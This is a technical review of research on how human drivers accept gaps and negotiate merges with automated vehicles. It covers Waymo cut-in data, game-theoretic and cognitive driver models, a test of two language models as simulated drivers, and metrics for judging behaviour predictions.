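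Mohammad and colleagues also cite three earlier studies that gave no such information and found no difference. Two are about pedestrians. The third is a simulator study by Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2022), *How do the recognizability and driving styles of automated vehicles affect human drivers…*, though it did find larger critical gaps when AVs were both recognisable and aggressive. *Gap Acceptance Behavior at Priority Intersections* (2022), a presentation on the same question, makes the comparison with defensive AVs. Drivers apparently noticed how the recognisable AVs drove and adjusted to it.

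A related simulator study, *Incorporating Behavioral Adaptation of Human Drivers in Predicting Traffic Efficiency of Mixed Traffic*, found that gap acceptance depended on whether drivers could recognise AVs, how the AVs drove and how common they were. Predictions that ignored these changes in gap acceptance underestimated the delay for drivers on the minor road by up to 75%. This suggests that drivers waited for larger gaps under some conditions, the opposite of what Soni and colleagues found.

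These results make more sense if drivers respond to what they expect an AV to do and what they stand to gain. Those expectations come only partly from how a researcher describes the AV. Responses also differ between drivers. In *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles*, more than 90% of participants changed their behaviour significantly, but in different ways, and an average can hide these differences.

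### Cut-ins in front of Waymo's cars

Alhuraish and colleagues used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of 9.1-second recordings from Waymo's cars. They wrote a program to find cut-ins in 25,906 of these recordings. For each cut-in, the program measured the gap between the rear of the car cutting in and the front of the vehicle behind it as the car entered the lane. The comparison group was cut-ins in front of human-driven vehicles within 75 metres of the Waymo car.

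| | In front of the AV | In front of HDVs |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Gaps of 5 to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| Gaps of 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median speed advantage over the vehicle behind | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

The difference in medians is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the two sets of gaps overlap heavily. If one gap were picked at random from each set, the gap in front of the AV would be smaller about 57% of the time.

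Gaps under 5 metres were rarer in front of AVs than in front of HDVs, the opposite of what we would expect if drivers were simply bolder in front of AVs. Gaps in front of HDVs varied more in both directions. This could reflect a wider mix of roads or less precise measurement, since the position of a Waymo car's own front bumper is known exactly but the positions of other vehicles have to be estimated.

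Cut-ins in front of the AV were more concentrated at highway speeds, while the others covered a broader range of urban driving. Alhuraish and colleagues repeated the comparison using only cases where the vehicle behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h, and the medians were still 7.51 and 9.25 metres. The speed of the vehicle behind therefore does not explain the difference, but road type or traffic density could.

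The relative speeds make the shorter gaps look less dangerous. In 91.4% of the cut-ins in front of the AV, the AV was not catching up with the other car, which was usually faster, so the gap was opening. The paper nevertheless says that drivers approached the AV at a higher "closing speed", and treats this as a sign that they expected the AV to give way.

At the median speeds, a gap of 7.58 metres in front of the AV grows by 1.9 metres per second, and a gap of 9.57 metres in front of an HDV grows by 1.1 metres per second. If the speeds stay the same, both gaps reach about 12 metres after 2.3 seconds. Drivers may have accepted a smaller initial gap in front of the AV because it was growing faster. The example that the paper calls "representative" is one of the exceptions, because the AV is catching up at 3 metres per second as the other car enters its lane.

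One of the measurements also cannot be correct as described. For cut-ins in front of the AV, the smallest distance during the lane change has a median of 12.1 metres. This is larger than the median gap at entry, even though entry is part of the lane change. The exact size of the 2-metre difference is therefore somewhat uncertain.

The study also covers only gaps that drivers accepted, so its results depend on which gaps were available, as in the earlier examples of estimating a critical gap. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that Waymo's cars keep a longer following distance, which may create the gaps. If an AV always leaves 20 metres to the car ahead, a 5-metre car that enters in the middle has 7.5 metres behind it. Human drivers leave anything from a few metres to 30 or more, and others can cut in only where there is plenty of room. The typical accepted gap in front of an HDV could therefore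 be longer even if drivers were equally willing to cut in on both. To measure willingness, researchers would also need data on the gaps that drivers rejected.

Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that AVs add a buffer of at least 2 metres when there is traffic in the next lane. They argue that an AV set to slow down at a gap of 9.57 metres might not react to one of 7.58 metres. But an AV that slows for any gap below 9.57 metres would react to the smaller gap too.

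A fixed buffer also ignores relative speed, which matters more. If an AV takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 3 m/s², it loses 3 metres of the gap when the other car is 3 m/s slower, 9 metres when the other car is 6 m/s slower, and none when the other car is faster. A longer following distance might also encourage more drivers to cut in. The data would be better used to test whether an AV's prediction model, if fitted to cut-ins between HDVs, also works for cut-ins in front of the AV. Determining whether short gaps lead to collisions requires crash records, which a later section covers.

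### Exploitation or a correct judgement of risk

The idea that people will exploit cautious AVs comes largely from a game-theoretic argument that Adam Millard-Ball published in 2018. As Trende and colleagues describe it, he modelled a pedestrian crossing in front of an AV as a game of chicken. Each side would prefer the other to give way, but the worst outcome for both is that neither does. Pedestrians normally hold back because a driver might not yield. If an AV always yields, they can go first without that risk.

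The same reasoning applies to a driver deciding whether to enter a gap. Let q be the probability that the other vehicle yields, B the benefit of going first and L the loss from a collision. Going is worthwhile when q × B > (1 − q) × L, or q > L / (B + L). If L is 999 times B, the driver needs to be more than 99.9% sure that the other vehicle will yield. Few human drivers yield reliably enough to meet that threshold, but an AV that always yields would meet it.

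A tenfold increase in B reduces the required certainty to 99.0%. This fits Trende and colleagues' finding that a time limit made drivers bolder in front of both kinds of vehicle, especially AVs. Unni and colleagues cite Millard-Ball's model as showing that pedestrians did take advantage of an AV, but the model is a prediction, not an observation.

Alhuraish and colleagues also consider a more innocent explanation. Drivers may have learned that AVs brake smoothly and reliably, and may correctly judge that a given gap is less risky in front of an AV. Both explanations amount to a higher q in the formula above, so researchers cannot tell them apart by observing smaller accepted gaps.

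A driver who exploits an AV expects it to give way, while one who merely perceives less risk expects it not to crash. Researchers could distinguish the two by using an AV that reliably avoids collisions but speeds up to close a gap whenever it can do so safely. Drivers who exploit AVs should stop trying to take small gaps in front of this one, while those who merely perceive less risk should continue. The aggressive AVs in the study by Reddy and colleagues do not clearly separate these explanations, because drivers may have thought the AVs were dangerous as well as unlikely to give way.

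Following drivers over time would also help, because a description of AVs could prompt drivers to exploit them immediately, but drivers have to watch AVs brake to get an accurate sense of the risk. Researchers could also record how hard the AV has to brake after each cut-in, since exploitation usually makes the other vehicle brake and a cut-in by a faster car often doesn't. Asking drivers is less reliable. In the experiment by Unni and colleagues, 7 of 12 drivers said they preferred to turn in front of AVs, yet the critical gaps were the same for AVs and human-driven vehicles.

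Alhuraish and colleagues ask whether AVs should vary their behaviour slightly to discourage exploitation. This might work, but probably less well than the formula suggests, because an AV could refuse to yield only when doing so was safe. A driver who knew this would risk a short delay rather than a collision.

### Nudging a left-turning driver

An AV can also influence drivers by the way it moves. The 2024 left-turn experiment by Zgonnikov and colleagues tested whether an oncoming AV with the right of way could affect a driver's decision by changing speed. The experiment did not include HDVs, so it cannot show whether people treat AVs differently.

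The automated vehicle (AV), which had nobody inside, appeared 80 metres away with a time-to-arrival (TTA) of 4.5 or 5.5 seconds. After a quarter of a second, it followed one of five speed profiles. It either held its speed, braked at 4 m/s² for one second and regained its speed over the next (a braking nudge), or accelerated at the same rate for one second and slowed to its original speed over the next (an acceleration nudge). In the two longer manoeuvres, it braked or accelerated at that rate for two seconds and kept its new speed. The 19 drivers, aged 22 to 28, faced each combination of TTA and speed profile 20 times, making 3,800 decisions in all.

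The table compares each AV manoeuvre with keeping a constant speed. The last column applies to a driver who would go half the time if the AV kept a constant speed.

| Manoeuvre | Coefficient | p | Effect on the odds of going | Chance of going |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long acceleration | −0.78 | < 0.001 | × 0.46 | 31% |
| Acceleration nudge | −0.13 | 0.35 | × 0.88 | 47% |
| Braking nudge | 0.50 | < 0.001 | × 1.65 | 62% |
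| Long braking | 1.50 | < 0.001 | × 4.5 | 82% |

An extra second of initial TTA multiplied the odds of a driver going by about 6. On that scale, the braking nudge had the same effect as an extra 0.27 seconds of TTA. The nudge puts the AV 4 metres behind where it would have been, which delays its arrival by 0.22 or 0.28 seconds, depending on its initial speed. Drivers therefore reacted about as much as the real delay justified, but those who went because of the nudge had only about a quarter of a second more to clear the junction.

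Long braking delayed the AV by more than 2.5 seconds, but it affected decisions only as much as an extra 0.8 seconds of time to arrival (TTA) would have. Many drivers had probably decided before most of the braking happened. Drivers who accepted the gap took 0.26 seconds longer to respond under long braking than when the AV held its speed. The nudges had no detectable effect on response times.

Drivers could press a button whenever they found the AV's behaviour confusing or strange. Long braking raised the odds of a button press about 30-fold, mostly in turns where the driver waited. The braking nudge roughly doubled the odds.

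Zgonnikov and colleagues compared eight drift-diffusion models and preferred the one described earlier, with constant boundaries and an initial bias towards going. Its drift rate is 0.55 × (TTA + 0.005 × d − 6.8). Suppose an AV with an initial TTA of 4.5 seconds has just finished the braking half of a nudge. Its TTA at its current speed is 4.3 seconds, which gives a drift rate of −1.2. If it had held its speed, the TTA would be 3.2 seconds and the drift rate −1.8. In this example the evidence still favours staying after the nudge, but it accumulates more slowly, which gives the initial bias and the noise more time to produce a "go" decision.

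Adding a separate term for the AV's acceleration did not improve the fit enough to justify the extra parameter. Braking seems to have affected drivers only by changing TTA and distance. The researchers fitted the models without the nudge trials and then used the models to predict those trials. The preferred model predicted the pattern of choices, but after a braking nudge its "stay" responses were 0.3 to 0.4 seconds too slow, apparently because drivers committed to waiting sooner than it predicted. Because the model leaves out changes of mind, its predictions for stronger nudges are less reliable.

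One second of braking lengthened the left-turn gap by about 3%, compared with about 1% for the strong nudge that had no detectable effect in the overtaking experiment.

Zgonnikov and colleagues do not yet recommend that AVs use braking nudges, partly because the manoeuvre is ambiguous. The AV brakes as if it were yielding but then asserts its priority, so a driver who takes the braking as yielding may start to turn just as the AV speeds up again.

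## Experiments and models in which two drivers influence each other

In the left-turn and overtaking experiments, software moved the oncoming vehicle on a preset course, so only the participant could react to the other vehicle. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *A model of communication-enabled traffic interactions*, call this the one-way interaction assumption. They accept it for car following, where the driver in front can mostly ignore the driver behind, but not for merging, where each driver adapts to the other.

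Suppose two cars are each 50 metres from a merge point, travelling at 10 m/s, and each driver predicts that the other will hold speed. Both brake at 1 m/s² to let the other through. Two seconds later, both are 32 metres from the merge point, travelling at 8 m/s and still on a collision course. If each driver now concludes that the other is yielding, both accelerate and remain on a collision course. Combining two one-driver models does not solve this problem, because neither model includes the driver's beliefs about how the other will respond.

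### Nine pairs of drivers at a merge

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, connected two simple simulators at Delft to observe this kind of negotiation. Nine pairs of participants, with an average age of 25, watched the road from above on separate screens. They controlled their cars with pedals, and the cars steered themselves. Each car came out of a tunnel 50 metres before the merge point, and the drivers took control once both cars were out. The researchers told them to keep their initial speed but avoid a collision, and said that neither had the right of way. The steering wheel vibrated when a driver strayed from the initial speed, and both drivers lost 20 seconds if they collided.

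There were 11 starting conditions, all of which would end in a collision if neither driver changed speed. They differed in the cars' speeds, by up to 0.8 m/s, and in the projected lead, which is how far ahead one car would be at the merge point if both kept their speeds. The projected lead was at most 4 metres, less than the length of a car. Each pair faced each condition ten times, for a total of 990 merges, 28 of which ended in a collision.

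The starting conditions largely determined who went first. In five of the 11 conditions, every trial without a collision had the same outcome, and in a sixth only one trial differed. Each metre of projected lead roughly tripled a driver's odds of going first. For a given projected lead, being 0.8 m/s faster divided those odds by about 15.

Faster drivers usually went second. If two cars are due to reach the merge point together, the faster one must start further back, by about 4 metres in this case, and drivers seem to have given this visible difference in position more weight than the difference in speed. A car that is 1 m/s faster gains 5 metres over the 5 seconds to the merge point, but the regression, rewritten in terms of starting positions, implies that drivers treated this advantage as worth only about 2 metres. Like the drivers in the overtaking simulator data described earlier, they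 allowed for speed, but not enough.

The starting conditions also affected how long the drivers took to resolve the conflict, measured from when they took control until their current speeds would no longer lead to a collision. The regression estimate is 1.6 seconds when neither driver had an advantage. With equal speeds, it falls to 0.6 seconds if the driver who went first had a projected lead of 4 metres, and rises to 2.6 seconds if that driver was projected to be 4 metres behind.

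Drivers held a roughly constant acceleration for a while, then switched abruptly to another, which produced triangular patterns in the graphs of speed over time. Many sped up or slowed down as soon as they took control, and usually one driver accelerated while the other braked. Siebinga and colleagues conclude that the drivers had already formed matching ideas of who would go first. But each participant merged with the same partner 110 times, so some of this agreement may have been habit.

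An earlier study of motorway traffic labelled drivers "rude" if they passed a merging car and "courteous" if they slowed to let it in. The results suggest that, where positions and speeds decide who goes first, these labels can reflect a driver's circumstances rather than character. An AV approaching a merge might therefore predict the order fairly well without guessing the other driver's personality, except when the two cars are evenly matched. The experiment deliberately left out right of way, which would change this.

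### Acting only when the risk is too high

In *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2024), the same researchers explain these patterns with drivers who make a plan and keep to it until it seems too risky. The model has four parts:

- The plan is a constant acceleration for the next 6 seconds. It minimises the sum of (v − v_d)² + a² over that time, where v is speed, v_d is the driver's desired speed and a is acceleration. Nothing in this sum penalises a collision.
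- Communication takes place only through the cars' motion. Each driver sees the other car's position and acceleration exactly, but its speed with some error.
- The belief is a set of probability distributions for where the other car will be at each quarter of a second. They are wider if that car has recently been erratic.
- The perceived risk is the probability, according to this belief, that the two cars will collide.

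When the risk exceeds an upper threshold, the driver makes a new plan that reduces it to well below a lower threshold. Once the risk has stayed below the lower threshold for 1.6 seconds, the driver plans again and returns to the desired speed.

Suppose a driver expects both cars to be level at the merge point, with an uncertainty of 4 metres (one standard deviation) about the other car's position. The cars are 4.5 metres long, so they collide if their front bumpers are less than 4.5 metres apart, which has a probability of 74%. A driver with an upper threshold of 50% and a lower threshold of 20% has to replan, and the model requires the new plan to bring the risk below 16%. To achieve this, the driver must expect the front bumpers to be about 8.5 metres apart, which leaves a gap of about 4 metres between the cars. The gap results only from uncertainty, since the driver has no explicit preference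 for a gap.

Each driver has personal thresholds, which explains why some drivers adjust more than others. In the third pair, the fitted upper thresholds were 0.49 for the left driver and 0.63 for the right. The left driver made most of the adjustments, while the right driver mostly held speed. The thresholds also depend on the cars' relative position and speed, because a driver who is behind usually has more responsibility to act.

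In 990 simulated merges, the model produced 29 collisions and an average gap of 4.8 metres, compared with 28 collisions and 4.5 metres in the experiment. It also reproduced the triangular speed patterns and the effects of projected lead and speed on which driver went first, although its speed effect was too weak. It was less accurate in reproducing the gaps that particular pairs kept in particular conditions. In a few runs, both simulated drivers braked and one came to a complete stop, which no human driver did.

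The model fits these results well, but this was not a test on held-out data. Siebinga and colleagues chose ten parameters by hand, some of them to match these results. They estimated each driver's thresholds from the change in speed during the first second of control. The gaps and the order of merging came later, so the model still had to predict beyond the data used to estimate the thresholds, but for the same drivers in the same conditions. According to Mohammad and colleagues, the approach has since worked well for more realistic merges.

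Small errors in the thresholds could greatly affect an AV that used the model. When Siebinga and colleagues raised one driver's lower threshold from 0.2 to 0.3 in simulations with an earlier version, the other driver no longer went first. The more cautious driver had failed to find a safe plan by braking, so it accelerated instead. The result also shows a weakness in the definition of risk, which includes the probability of a collision but not the danger of driving fast.

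### The Commotions model: considering what the other driver wants

The simulated drivers in the merging model predict the other car's movement only from how it has moved. They do not consider what its driver wants. Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining human interactions on the road*, built a model that does, known as the Commotions model after the project that produced it. The model treats both road users in the same way, and each repeats these steps many times a second:

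1. Perceive the other road user's position with random error. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements over time, gives a range of plausible positions and speeds. The model draws one of these at random.
2. Consider a few possible actions. For a driver, these are small changes in acceleration, or no change.
3. Value each action. This means adding up the future rewards of passing first or second after taking it. Progress counts in its favour, while high speed, strong acceleration and breaking priority rules count against it. Earlier rewards count more than later ones.
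4. Do the same calculation from the other road user's point of view and combine it with how they have been moving. This gives the probability that they will go first or yield after each possible action.
5. Combine the results, weighting the value of each action by those probabilities.
6. Add the new values to a running average, in which older values gradually fade.
7. Change speed only if the best action beats making no change by a set margin.

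Step 5 can be written as

V(a) = Σ P(b | a) × V(a | b)

where a is the driver's own action and b is what the other road user does. Suppose a driver is deciding whether to brake, with these invented values:

| Driver's action | Value if the other yields | Value if the other goes | Probability that the other goes | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.6 | −0.8 | 40% | 0.04 |
| Brake | 0.2 | 0.3 | 70% | 0.27 |

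Braking makes the other driver more likely to go, and the calculation accounts for this. The driver does not brake immediately, because the running averages take time to become different enough. If both averages start at 0, fade with a time constant of 0.5 seconds and must differ by 0.1 before the driver brakes, braking starts after about 0.3 seconds.

This delay plays the same role as the accumulation of evidence in the drift-diffusion model. But here the calculation continues after the driver decides, so a simulated driver can begin to go and then reverse that decision.

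### Which behaviour needs which part

Markkula and colleagues started with a simple version of the model and added parts until it could reproduce five known behaviours, all from encounters between drivers and pedestrians. The last row of the table describes an additional pattern from a simulator experiment.

| Behaviour | What the model needed |
|---|---|
| A pedestrian slows before crossing in front of a yielding car | Values looking only half a second ahead |
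| A pedestrian starts to cross before a yielding car has stopped | Values looking only half a second ahead |
| A driver brakes harder than necessary and stops short, encouraging a pedestrian to cross | Long-term values, and an estimate of how the driver's own actions affect the pedestrian |
| A driver speeds up to assert priority | The same two parts, though the effect was weaker than in people |
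| A pedestrian slows before crossing in front of a car that is not yielding | Noisy perception, once the model could produce the other four |
| Pedestrians facing a yielding car tend to start crossing either early or when it has almost stopped | Kalman filtering and evidence accumulation |

Drivers need to look ahead to stop short. Braking harder than necessary makes the pedestrian more likely to cross, which ends the wait sooner, but a driver who considers only the next half-second does not see this benefit.

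Noisy perception makes people hesitate because the value of crossing falls more if the car is closer than it seems than it rises if the car is farther away. Suppose crossing is worth −0.8 if the car is 3 seconds away, 0.4 if it is 4 seconds away and 0.5 if it is 5 seconds away. A pedestrian who knows the time is 4 seconds should cross. If the time is equally likely to be 3 or 5 seconds, the average value is −0.15, and slowing down becomes more attractive. When Markkula and colleagues instead added noise directly to the values, the simulated pedestrians both sped up and slowed down, with no particular tendency to slow.

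They then tested the chosen version on 1,280 encounters between 32 drivers and 32 pedestrians in linked simulators. Although they had not fitted it to these data, it predicted well how the chance of going first depended on the initial time gap and on whether there was a zebra crossing. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the merging model, but it comes from encounters between drivers and pedestrians. Some versions of the model got stuck at a standstill, and the model's priority assertion remained modest.

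Schumann and colleagues adapted the Commotions model to encounters between two vehicles (the next section covers its prediction results). Letting both simulated vehicles adapt gave no consistent advantage over assuming that the vehicle with priority would hold its speed, possibly because drivers with priority often do. Two-way influence probably matters more where priority is unclear, as in the merging experiment.

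### Merging as a game

Game theory was the established way to model two drivers together long before either of these models. It represents an encounter as a table of choices and payoffs. The payoffs below are invented and are in seconds lost, with driver A's first in each cell.

| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | −100, −100 | 0, −2 |
| A yields | −2, 0 | −4, −4 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which neither player could do better by changing only their own choice. This table has two obvious equilibria, in which one driver goes and the other yields, but the payoffs don't determine which driver should go.

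In another equilibrium, both drivers choose at random, each going with probability p. This is stable only if going and yielding have the same expected payoff, so −100 × p = −2 × p − 4 × (1 − p), which gives p = 4/102, or 3.9%. Both drivers would then yield in 92% of encounters. A larger collision penalty makes them yield even more often. In the merging experiment, by contrast, one driver usually started by accelerating and the other by braking.

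Some games allow for this by making the payoffs depend on positions and speeds. *A Game Theory-Based Approach for Modeling Autonomous Vehicle Behavior* (Smirnov, Liu and colleagues, 2021) does so for an AV trying to enter a queue at traffic lights. The AV can change lane or stay, and the driver behind the gap can let it in or refuse. In simulator tests, the model correctly predicted every case in which the participant let the AV in and 83.3% of the others. The errors involved drivers who were slow to move off when the lights turned green. The game could not account for their slowness, which was not a choice about the AV, because it explains all behaviour as choice.

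The merging experiment is stronger evidence against models in which drivers continuously choose the best acceleration. Such models typically penalise the square of the difference between actual and desired speed, which produces curved speed profiles. Siebinga and colleagues found speed profiles made of straight lines with sharp corners. Their model also uses a squared penalty, but its simulated drivers minimise it only when they replan, and they choose only among constant accelerations.

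This evidence does not rule out games that treat merging as a single decision about who goes first. In Kita's 1999 merging game, the outcome depends on initial positions and speeds, which the experiment supports. At a busy urban intersection, *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (2020) found that a Nash equilibrium with random errors fitted drivers' choices of manoeuvre better than the other models tested. So game theory may describe drivers' choices fairly well if it allows for mistakes, but describe poorly how they use the pedals.

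Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings*, tested the equilibrium assumption more directly, using what appears to be the same 32 driver–pedestrian pairs as Markkula and colleagues. Their preferred model comes from behavioural game theory, which models how people actually play games. In this model, each player gradually builds a preference by sampling possible outcomes, giving more weight to those the other player seems likely to choose. It reduced the error in predicting who went first by 70% at zebra crossings and 67% elsewhere, compared with a conventional game solved by Nash equilibrium. The researchers had also revised the payoffs, so the change in how players reason may not account for the whole improvement.

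A game can also fit the data well with an implausible payoff. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026), 27 people each crossed 20 times in front of a real AV, and in contested encounters the pedestrian went first 57% of the time. The game fitted best when a collision was only as bad for the pedestrian as losing 3 seconds, which is implausibly low. The participants presumably trusted the vehicle not to hit them, so the fitted payoff reflected both how bad a collision would be and how unlikely they thought it was. A planner that reused this payoff on a public road would greatly overestimate how boldly people without that trust would act. A later section covers planners that use games to choose an AV's own actions.

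### Active inference and an oncoming car in the wrong lane

Active inference is a theory from computational neuroscience that describes behaviour as minimising surprise. In this theory, people have expectations about what they will observe and act to make them come true. Drivers expect to stay in their lane, travel at about their chosen speed and not hit anything. If a plan seems likely to violate these expectations, they look for a better one.

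In this theory, the driver chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy. A plan's expected free energy is lower if the plan is likely to lead to observations the driver prefers, which gives it pragmatic value, or if it will reduce uncertainty, which gives it epistemic value. Edging out to see past a truck, for example, has epistemic value even if the driver then decides not to overtake.

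*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) applied this theory to emergencies. Its simulated driver judges how far away another vehicle is and how fast it is approaching from how large it looks and how quickly its image grows. When the image grows too slowly to notice, the driver cannot detect a change in speed. This is one of the earlier explanations for why nudges failed at over 200 metres.

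The driver then imagines several possible paths for the other vehicle, favouring those that follow traffic rules until the vehicle breaks those rules. As the current plan looks worse, surprise accumulates until it reaches a threshold and triggers a new plan. Surprise accumulates much as evidence does in a drift-diffusion model, but it determines when to change plan rather than which of two options to choose. The driver compares only a limited number of new plans, so the chosen one may not be the best.

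In the scenario most relevant to overtaking, an oncoming car suddenly steers into the driver's lane. For each of three variants, the researchers compared 64 simulations with 21 or 22 human responses from a British driving simulator. When the car cut across steeply, most people escaped by steering towards the opposite lane. When it entered only part of the lane, they typically steered towards the shoulder. At an intermediate angle, neither side offered a clear escape and most people crashed.

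The model reproduced all three patterns. At the intermediate angle, the simulated driver crashed in 82.3% of simulations, partly because it kept predicting that the other car would return to its own lane. Letting it consider ten times as many plans reduced this to 51.6%, so limited planning explains some of the crashes but not most of them. Typical response times were close to the human ones, which were about 3.5 to 4.5 seconds from the start of the incursion. The model reproduced steering less accurately in the shallow variant, where it responded at least half a second too late.

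Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters by hand to fit this scenario and another in which the car ahead brakes. They then tested the unchanged model on a third, in which a car turns into the driver's path at an intersection, and reported a close match with data from a Canadian simulator. Few driver models have passed a test on a type of encounter they were not fitted to.

This is collision avoidance rather than gap acceptance, because the driver has no gap to accept or reject. The interaction is also one-way, since the other car follows a set path whatever the driver does. The results are more useful for an AV that is overtaking and has to predict how the oncoming driver will respond. They suggest that an AV still in the wrong lane should make its intended path as obvious as possible. An oncoming driver who cannot tell whether the AV will return to its lane may respond too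 late, or steer into the path the AV is about to take.

### Two language models take the wheel

Someone must design each of these models for a type of encounter and usually fit it to data. A general-purpose language model might not need either step. To test this, Mohammad and colleagues gave the merging task to OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both released in the first half of 2025.

Two copies of the same model controlled the two cars. Once a second, each copy received a written description of the cars' positions and speeds, their recent movements and its previous plan. The prompt also included instructions to drive like a human, avoid collisions and keep a cautious distance. Each copy chose whether to merge first or yield and returned accelerations for the next 4 seconds. The simulator used the first second of these. Each model completed 110 trials with no training on the task.

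| | Humans | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | 2.83% | 0% | 25.45% |
| Mean gap at the merge | 3.85 m | 9.28 m | 3.84 m |
| Average deviation from initial speed | 0.66 m/s | 1.34 m/s | 0.70 m/s |
| Merges in which both drivers changed speed substantially | 53.0% | 94.5% | 42.7% |
| Coefficient for each metre of projected lead | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0.50 |
| Coefficient for each m/s of extra speed | −3.30 | −0.57 | 2.12 |

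The human data come from the nine pairs described above. The mean gap of 3.85 metres is smaller than the 4.5 metres that Siebinga and colleagues reported, perhaps because the two papers measured it differently.

Gemini's average gap almost exactly matched the human average, but Gemini collided nine times as often. The average covers only the 82 merges that did not end in a collision. o3 left more than twice the human gap, and both of its cars almost always changed speed. It had no collisions, but that could be chance. At the human rate, 110 merges would produce about three collisions on average, and none about 4% of the time.

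Neither model would provide realistic traffic for testing an AV. Simulated drivers like o3 would make merging too easy, while drivers like Gemini would cause many collisions that human drivers would avoid.

Both models reproduced some human patterns. They changed acceleration in steps, and a car with a larger projected lead was more likely to go first. Among human drivers, the faster one is less likely to go first for a given projected lead, but neither model reproduced this. Speed had no clear effect for o3 (p = 0.25) and the opposite effect for Gemini.

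The researchers suggest that a written description may not support this kind of reasoning about position and speed together. The coefficients suggest a different explanation for o3, which did not share the human tendency to give speed too little weight. In o3's merges, an extra 1 m/s had about the same effect as a head start of 4.5 metres, close to the 5 metres that a car actually gains by the merge point. The equivalent head start was about 2 metres for human drivers and about 9 metres for Gemini. o3 received exact speeds as numbers and seems to have used them well.

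The wording of the prompt also affected the results. When the researchers left out either o3's previous plan or the instruction to choose between merging first and yielding, o3 showed the human response to speed and matched all five of the patterns they checked, but its average gap was still more than 9 metres. Gemini never showed the human response to speed. Removing the instruction to drive like a human reduced Gemini's collision rate to 14.55% (8 collisions in 55 trials), although a difference of that size could be due to chance. No change to the prompt improved both models in every respect, so anyone using a language model as a simulated driver would need to test that model with the same prompt they plan to use.

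## How well driver models predict decisions they were not fitted to

Researchers have judged most of the models described so far on the same decisions they used to fit them. An AV needs something harder, a forecast for a driver it has never met. There are four kinds of test, and a model can pass one and fail another:

- Fit: the model matches the decisions that researchers used to set its parameters.
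- Qualitative patterns: the model reproduces trends, such as more drivers accepting longer gaps.
- Held-out data: the model predicts decisions that researchers kept aside during fitting.
- Unintuitive cases: the model predicts the few drivers who accept a very short gap or refuse a very long one.

Suppose researchers record 1,000 drivers at a junction, each facing a slightly different gap. Of these, 980 pull out if the gap is longer than 5 seconds and wait if it is shorter, while the other 20 pull out with a car about 3 seconds away. A lookup table of each gap and decision fits these data perfectly but can't predict decisions for any other gap. A model that gives a 50% chance of acceptance at 3 seconds and 52% at 9 seconds reproduces the trend but fits badly. A 5-second threshold should be right about 98% of new drivers at the same junction, but it misses everyone who pulls out early, the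 drivers an automated vehicle most needs to anticipate.

Held-out tests also measure different things depending on which data researchers hold out. The cross-validation of the left-turn model held out types of gap. If researchers instead held out a random fifth of the turns, nearly all of the 16 drivers would appear in both the fitting data and the test data, so the test would show little about how well the model predicts the decisions of new drivers.

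### Scoring a prediction

The invented predictions below are for eight drivers who each face an oncoming AV.

| Driver | Predicted chance of accepting the gap | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | Accepted |
| B | 80% | Accepted |
| C | 60% | Rejected |
| D | 40% | Rejected |
| E | 30% | Accepted |
| F | 20% | Rejected |
| G | 10% | Rejected |
| H | 5% | Rejected |

The simplest score is accuracy. If a predicted chance of acceptance above 50% counts as a prediction that the driver will accept, the model correctly predicts the decisions of six out of eight drivers, or 75%. Accuracy is misleading when one outcome dominates, because a model that always predicts rejection scores 90% wherever drivers reject 90% of gaps.

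The area under the curve (AUC) is less sensitive to this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted gap has a higher predicted chance of acceptance than a randomly chosen rejected one. In the table, three accepted and five rejected gaps make 15 pairs. Drivers A and B rank above all five drivers who rejected their gaps, and E ranks above three of them, so the AUC is 13/15, or 0.87. Random predictions give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

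Models that predict whole paths usually get a different score, the average displacement error (ADE), which is the average distance between the predicted and actual positions over the forecast. *ROSA* (2026), a paper on speed advice at roundabouts, describes ADE and the error at the final moment as typical measures.

Average displacement error (ADE) can be the same whether or not a model predicts the driver's decision correctly. If a model predicts that a driver will stay at the line for the next 2 seconds, but the driver pulls out at 2 m/s², the errors after 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 seconds are 0.25, 1, 2.25 and 4 metres, so the ADE is about 1.9 metres. A driver who waits 1.9 metres behind the predicted position produces the same ADE, although that error hardly matters and the first could lead to a crash.

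Schumann, Kober and Zgonnikov (2022), in *Benchmarking Behavior Prediction Models in Gap Acceptance Scenarios*, proposed a measure based on the error that a planner most needs to avoid, which is missing an accepted gap. Recall is the share of accepted gaps that a model identifies. The true-negative rate under perfect recall is the share of rejecting drivers who still fall below the cutoff once it is low enough for the model to identify every accepted gap. In the table, the cutoff has to drop to 30% to include driver E. Three of the five rejecting drivers (F, G and H) are below that, so the rate is 60%. The AV would brake unnecessarily for the other two, C and D.

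They apply this measure at the last moment when a prediction is still useful. An AV travelling at 15 m/s that brakes at 3 m/s² needs 37.5 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.5 seconds at constant speed. Further away, it can wait for more information, so a wrong forecast does little harm, but any closer it can no longer guarantee a safe stop. Missing an acceptance at 37.5 metres takes safety out of the AV's control, whereas a false alarm causes one uncomfortable stop. The most useful measure of a model for planning is therefore how much needless braking it could prevent without missing any acceptances.

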